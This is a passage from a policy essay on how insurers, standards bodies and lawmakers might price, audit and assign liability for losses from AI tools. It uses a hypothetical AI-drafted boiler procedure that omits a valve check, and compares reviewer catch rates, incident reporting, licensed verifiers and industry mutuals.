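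Supporters of insurance as regulation often cite an unpublished estimate by nuclear insurers. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government-commissioned report had estimated one every 20,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean an accident about every four years, and the report's rate one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

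The result is less impressive than it looks, because insurers charge extra for uncertainty and, as Trout notes, tend to set high prices for new risks. Caution alone would have led them to set premiums that implied frequent accidents, even if they knew no more about reactors than the government did.

Trout also says that serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and credits insurers with much of the decline. But the federal regulator was inspecting the same plants, and the operators had reason to police each other, since an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

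This arrangement would be hard to repeat for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) points out that the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, while businesses have built AI into millions of processes. An insurer can send an engineer to a hundred plants but not to every contractor that uses AI to draft boiler procedures.

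### Learning from claims after the dispute ends

The Closed Claims Project in anaesthesia may be a better model for AI review. Malpractice cases normally depend on fault, and the equipment, the drug and the doctor can all contribute to the same injury. The project's researchers use insurers' records of past claims to develop new safety measures for anaesthetists. Trout and colleagues credit it with helping to cut deaths sharply, lower premiums and widen cover.

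Anaesthesia has improved in other ways too, so it is uncertain how much of the fall is due to the project. But the project suggests that insurers can learn from losses even when blame is hard to assign. Once a claim has closed, lawyers have less reason to keep the findings confidential, and researchers can ask what would have prevented the injury without deciding who should have paid for it.

Insurers have also used claims experience to teach customers how to avoid blame. Trout cites Shauhin Talesh's 2015 study of insurance against employees' discrimination claims. Talesh found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits and did much less to promote fair workplaces.

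### What AI insurers ask about human review

According to CSIS, underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer, already ask customers structured questions about how they govern their AI before covering it. AIUC makes its cover conditional on certification against its own standard, AIUC-1, with quarterly tests by outside evaluators.

Trout and colleagues suggest other questions for underwriters to ask, including whether the system recommends actions or carries them out, who is responsible for managing it and how much human oversight there is. Ideally, underwriters would also learn how often reviewers override the AI.

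The override rate depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how carefully people review its work. Suppose two contractors each produce 10,000 drafts a year, and their supervisors override a draft only when they find a dangerous error.

| | Better tool, careful review | Worse tool, careless review |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drafts | 33 | 100 |
| Share that supervisors catch | 90% | 30% |
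| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Dangerous procedures that reach technicians | 3 | 70 |

An insurer that saw only the 30 overrides would charge both contractors the same, although one lets through more than 20 times as many dangerous procedures.

Standards for AI systems differ in how much an insurer would learn from them about the tool. Trout and colleagues compare how four of these standards treat hallucinations, false content that an AI system presents as fact. Trout and two co-authors disclose that they work for AIUC.

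| Standard | Issuer | Treatment of hallucinations | Must the system reach a set score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Does not mention them, but requires general validation | No |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, the US standards agency | Recommends safeguards | No |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Requires checks for invalid output in general | No |
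| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Prescribes safeguards such as filters and citations | Yes |

(The ISO in the table is not the Insurance Services Office.)

Even the strictest of these treatments could miss the boiler error. A filter that checks whether a source supports each statement would pass the draft, because every line was correct. To catch the error, the filter would also have to check whether the draft had left anything out.

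### Whether requiring a review reduces harm

There is little direct evidence on whether a review requirement prevents losses. CSIS's survey of the AI insurance market cites no claims or audit results that test such a requirement. Trout and colleagues recommend heavy auditing in the market's early years, partly so that insurers can learn which controls reduce losses. An AIUC-1 certificate shows that a company passed an audit, but finding out whether certified companies hurt fewer people would require comparing their claims with those of uncertified companies.

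The experiments on reviewers, in which catch rates ranged from about 25% to almost 90%, give some indirect evidence. Reviewers at either end of that range would satisfy a policy condition that only requires a person to approve each draft.

A condition of this kind can still save an insurer money by shifting liability to someone else. The boiler contractor owes $600,000 when its own employee approves the faulty draft. If an independent engineer approves it, the contractor owes only $150,000 under several liability, and the engineer owes the other $450,000. The contractor's insurer could therefore save $450,000 by requiring an outside signature, even if the engineer never finds an error. It gains less from requiring the signature of the contractor's own supervisor, because the contractor is liable for that supervisor anyway. The vendor's insurer has a similar reason to want customers to promise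 to check everything.

An insurer that wanted to reduce injuries could test the human reviewers. Trout and colleagues recommend planting faults in systems of several AI agents to see whether the rest of the system stops them from spreading, and the same test would work on people. An auditor could slip 50 faulty boiler drafts into a year's work and withdraw any that a supervisor approved. A careful team might find 45 of them and a careless one 15. The insurer could then base premiums on the share of faults each team caught, without waiting for an explosion or deciding whose fault it was.

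The contractor would need to guard against a planted draft reaching a technician by mistake. Supervisors might also become more alert because they knew about the test, and the insurer would welcome that alertness as long as the testing continued.

### Pricing from tests instead of past claims

Testing is also central to Trout and colleagues' July 2026 plan, which covers everything from incident data to claims handling. They argue that AI changes too quickly for insurers to wait for years of claims. Their pricing formula is:

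premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation risk) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Realistic tests of the current system would provide much of the data for estimating how often it fails, and deliberate attempts to break it would indicate how bad a failure could be. Exposure is how much the customer uses the system, and accumulation risk is the chance that one fault affects many customers at once.

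This would let an insurer price the boiler vendor's tool without a history of boiler accidents and without dividing blame for any. But the formula has no separate term for the reviewer, so the insurer would have to account for the reviewer's work in the adjustment for system features. With the same tool, supervisors who catch 30% of dangerous drafts let through seven times as many as supervisors who catch 90%, and an insurer that tested only the tool would miss the difference.

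The plan's main practical difficulty is that its parts depend on one another. Insurers can't price well without shared data, and each would rather keep its own. Trout and colleagues reply that insurers have cooperated before, as in 1894, when property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. Its certification mark became a common condition of getting insurance. But an electrical appliance usually stays the same after it is sold, whereas an AI vendor may change its model several times a year, so insurers would have to keep repeating the tests.

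### Shared incident reports

Better incident reporting is the proposal with the broadest support. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require it instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data, and Trout agrees that disclosure rules help.

CSIS proposes two systems for reporting AI incidents. NIST would run a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one NASA has run for aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send NASA tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because reporting gives them some protection from punishment. A separate law would require companies to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Illinois already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

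For joint losses, these reports would have to describe the human review as well as the AI's error. Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators ask whether human oversight worked and whether staff had come to rely too much on the system. If the form had no space for this, 500 boiler reports would record 500 AI omissions without telling insurers how the supervisors missed them. A more detailed form takes longer to complete, though, and some reviewers of the plan worried about the burden on firms that only use AI. Trout and colleagues answer that an AI database could cover only general types of failure and leave industry details to existing reporting systems.

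The main objection is that companies won't report incidents that make them look bad. Trout and colleagues concede this for developers' near misses and conclude that some reporting must be compulsory. To encourage honesty, CSIS would keep reports out of lawsuits. That protection could hurt the tenant, who might need a report to prove that the vendor knew its tool left out safety checks. Lawmakers could limit this harm by protecting only the report, so the tenant could still obtain the drafts and logs behind it.

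### Logs and forensic reports

A database can show how often a type of error happens, but an insurer needs records of the particular case to settle a claim. Trout and colleagues want standards and policies to require logs of an AI system's inputs, outputs and software version. For major claims, insurers could also ask for a structured forensic report before they pay.

Some policies exclude failures in the underlying model beneath a vendor's product. To apply this exclusion, a claims adjuster might have to run the same request on the model alone, then check the product's instructions and the documents the product retrieved. In the boiler case, these tests could show whether the model dropped the valve check or the vendor's search software supplied an outdated manual. They would show less about whether the supervisor could have caught the omission.

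Such work is expensive, and Trout and colleagues accept that few claims would justify it, but they reply that the records should at least exist when a claim is large enough. If each percentage point of fault is worth $10,000, a $50,000 investigation would pay for itself if it moved more than five points from the contractor to the vendor.

But that would only shift the loss from one company's insurer to another's. The investigation would prevent injuries if its findings changed how people designed the tool or reviewed its drafts, but the lawyers Schwarcz and Wolff describe have reason to keep such findings private. Trout and colleagues therefore ask governments to change the liability and court disclosure rules that reward companies for hiding what they learn.

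### Agreeing on exclusions before a loss

Verisk, ISO's parent company, confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting new exclusions for AI agents. CSIS wants the NAIC to bring state insurance regulators and federal officials together before AI exclusions spread further. The group would recommend how broad exclusions should be and map which losses businesses can no longer insure. It would also set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI, excludes it or leaves the question open. In 2019, Lloyd's of London began to demand a similar declaration about cyber risks.

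Insurers that have to choose whether to cover AI may exclude it. CSIS accepts that some will, but replies that customers can at least see the gap in cover and ask someone to fill it. Abraham and another insurance scholar, Catherine Sharkey, expect worries about AI's insurability to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should develop, as it did for cyber risks. CSIS answers that better information would help that market develop sooner.

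A declaration that a policy excludes AI would not settle a joint loss, because the contractor and its insurer could still argue about the supervisor's lapse. Regulators could ask insurers to state, in one sentence added to each exclusion, whether it applies when an employee's careless review also contributed to the injury. Either answer would settle most of the dispute. If the exclusion did apply, the contractor would know before the explosion that it needed other cover.

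This would cost far less than investigating each loss afterwards. By itself, it wouldn't make the supervisor open the manual.

### Licensed verifiers

CSIS also supports independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the government to test AI systems against agreed standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, sponsored the CSIS report. A Connecticut law of June 2026 allows up to five such bodies in a pilot starting in July 2027, and verification will count as evidence in civil lawsuits. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August 2026, would go much further by presuming that a verified system's owner is not liable for the kinds of harm the verification covers. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, misrepresentation or concealment.

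Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that AI developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities similarly shopped around for favourable credit ratings. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and that the bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. An insurer that relied on a verification would still have its own money at risk.

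The Ohio presumption creates another problem for joint losses. If the boiler vendor had a verification that covered missing safety steps, the tenant might be unable to collect the vendor's $300,000 without proving misconduct, which might leave the contractor as the only realistic source of compensation. Courts would spend less time on attribution, but only because lawmakers had decided much of it in advance. The vendor would also have little financial reason to fix errors that the verifier didn't test for. Connecticut's approach avoids most of these problems because jurors can weigh the verification alongside the other evidence.

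### No-fault and channelled liability

No-fault rules and channelled liability, which makes one party exclusively liable, would make some of this attribution unnecessary. Trout supports no-fault liability for AI catastrophes so that insurers spend their money on preventing harm instead of shifting blame. Trout and colleagues suggest channelling liability, partly because that makes the risk easier to insure.

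If the vendor alone paid for boiler injuries, though, the contractor would save money by skipping reviews. The vendor could discourage this if it has logs showing which customers approve drafts within seconds, by charging those customers more or refusing to serve them. That could work for software that runs on the vendor's own servers, but less well if the review happens elsewhere.

A no-fault scheme also has to define which injuries it covers. Workers' compensation covers injuries at work, and nuclear liability covers accidents at nuclear plants, and both are usually easy to identify. A scheme for injuries caused by AI would be harder to run. The contractor's lawyers could blame the boiler explosion on the AI's omission while the scheme's lawyers blamed the supervisor, which is much the same dispute that an AI exclusion produces.

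Lawmakers could avoid that argument by defining the scheme without mentioning AI. For example, they might make contractors pay for every injury caused by faulty boiler servicing, whether a person or a machine wrote the procedure. The tenant would have a simpler claim, and the contractor would have a reason to choose better tools and review their output more carefully. The vendor's incentive to improve its tool would depend on its contract with the contractor.

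### An industry mutual, a mandate and a federal backstop

The most ambitious proposals concern disasters that ordinary insurers could not afford. Trout proposes that leading AI developers insure each other through a mutual, as nuclear operators do through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Members would have an interest in each other's safety and could fund research that no single company wants to pay for.

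If they refused, Trout would have governments require insurance and make insurers provide it jointly. The requirement would apply only to a few developers and to specified catastrophes, with cover of about $2 billion or more. Trout would not let developers meet it through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive is too close to its owner to restrain it. Trout expects little from a broader mandate that made many ordinary users of AI buy smaller policies, because insurers would divide their attention among too many customers and would probably wait for claims before working out the risks.

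Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about assessing AI companies apply here too. Trout replies that a mutual could borrow engineers from its members, as nuclear organisations have done. A single industry insurer could also discourage better safety methods. Courts in negligence cases compare a company with normal industry practice, so a new precaution could make every member that hadn't adopted it look careless. To address this, Trout proposes strict liability, which would make normal practice irrelevant.

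CSIS proposes adding a federal backstop. Developers' private insurance would pay first, then an industry fund, and the government would cover only what remained. A government guarantee can encourage risk-taking, but CSIS argues that the industry would lose its own money before taxpayers lost any. CSIS also wants the law to define in advance which events qualify. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over an exclusion for acts of war, and they didn't settle the dispute, worth about $1.4 billion, until 2024.

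These arrangements would not help the victim of a single boiler explosion, but they might help if one model left the valve check out of procedures for thousands of buildings and the law counted this as a catastrophe. Blame would also be easier to assign then, because if hundreds of supervisors at different firms had missed the omission, each contractor would have good evidence that a reasonably careful reviewer could miss it.
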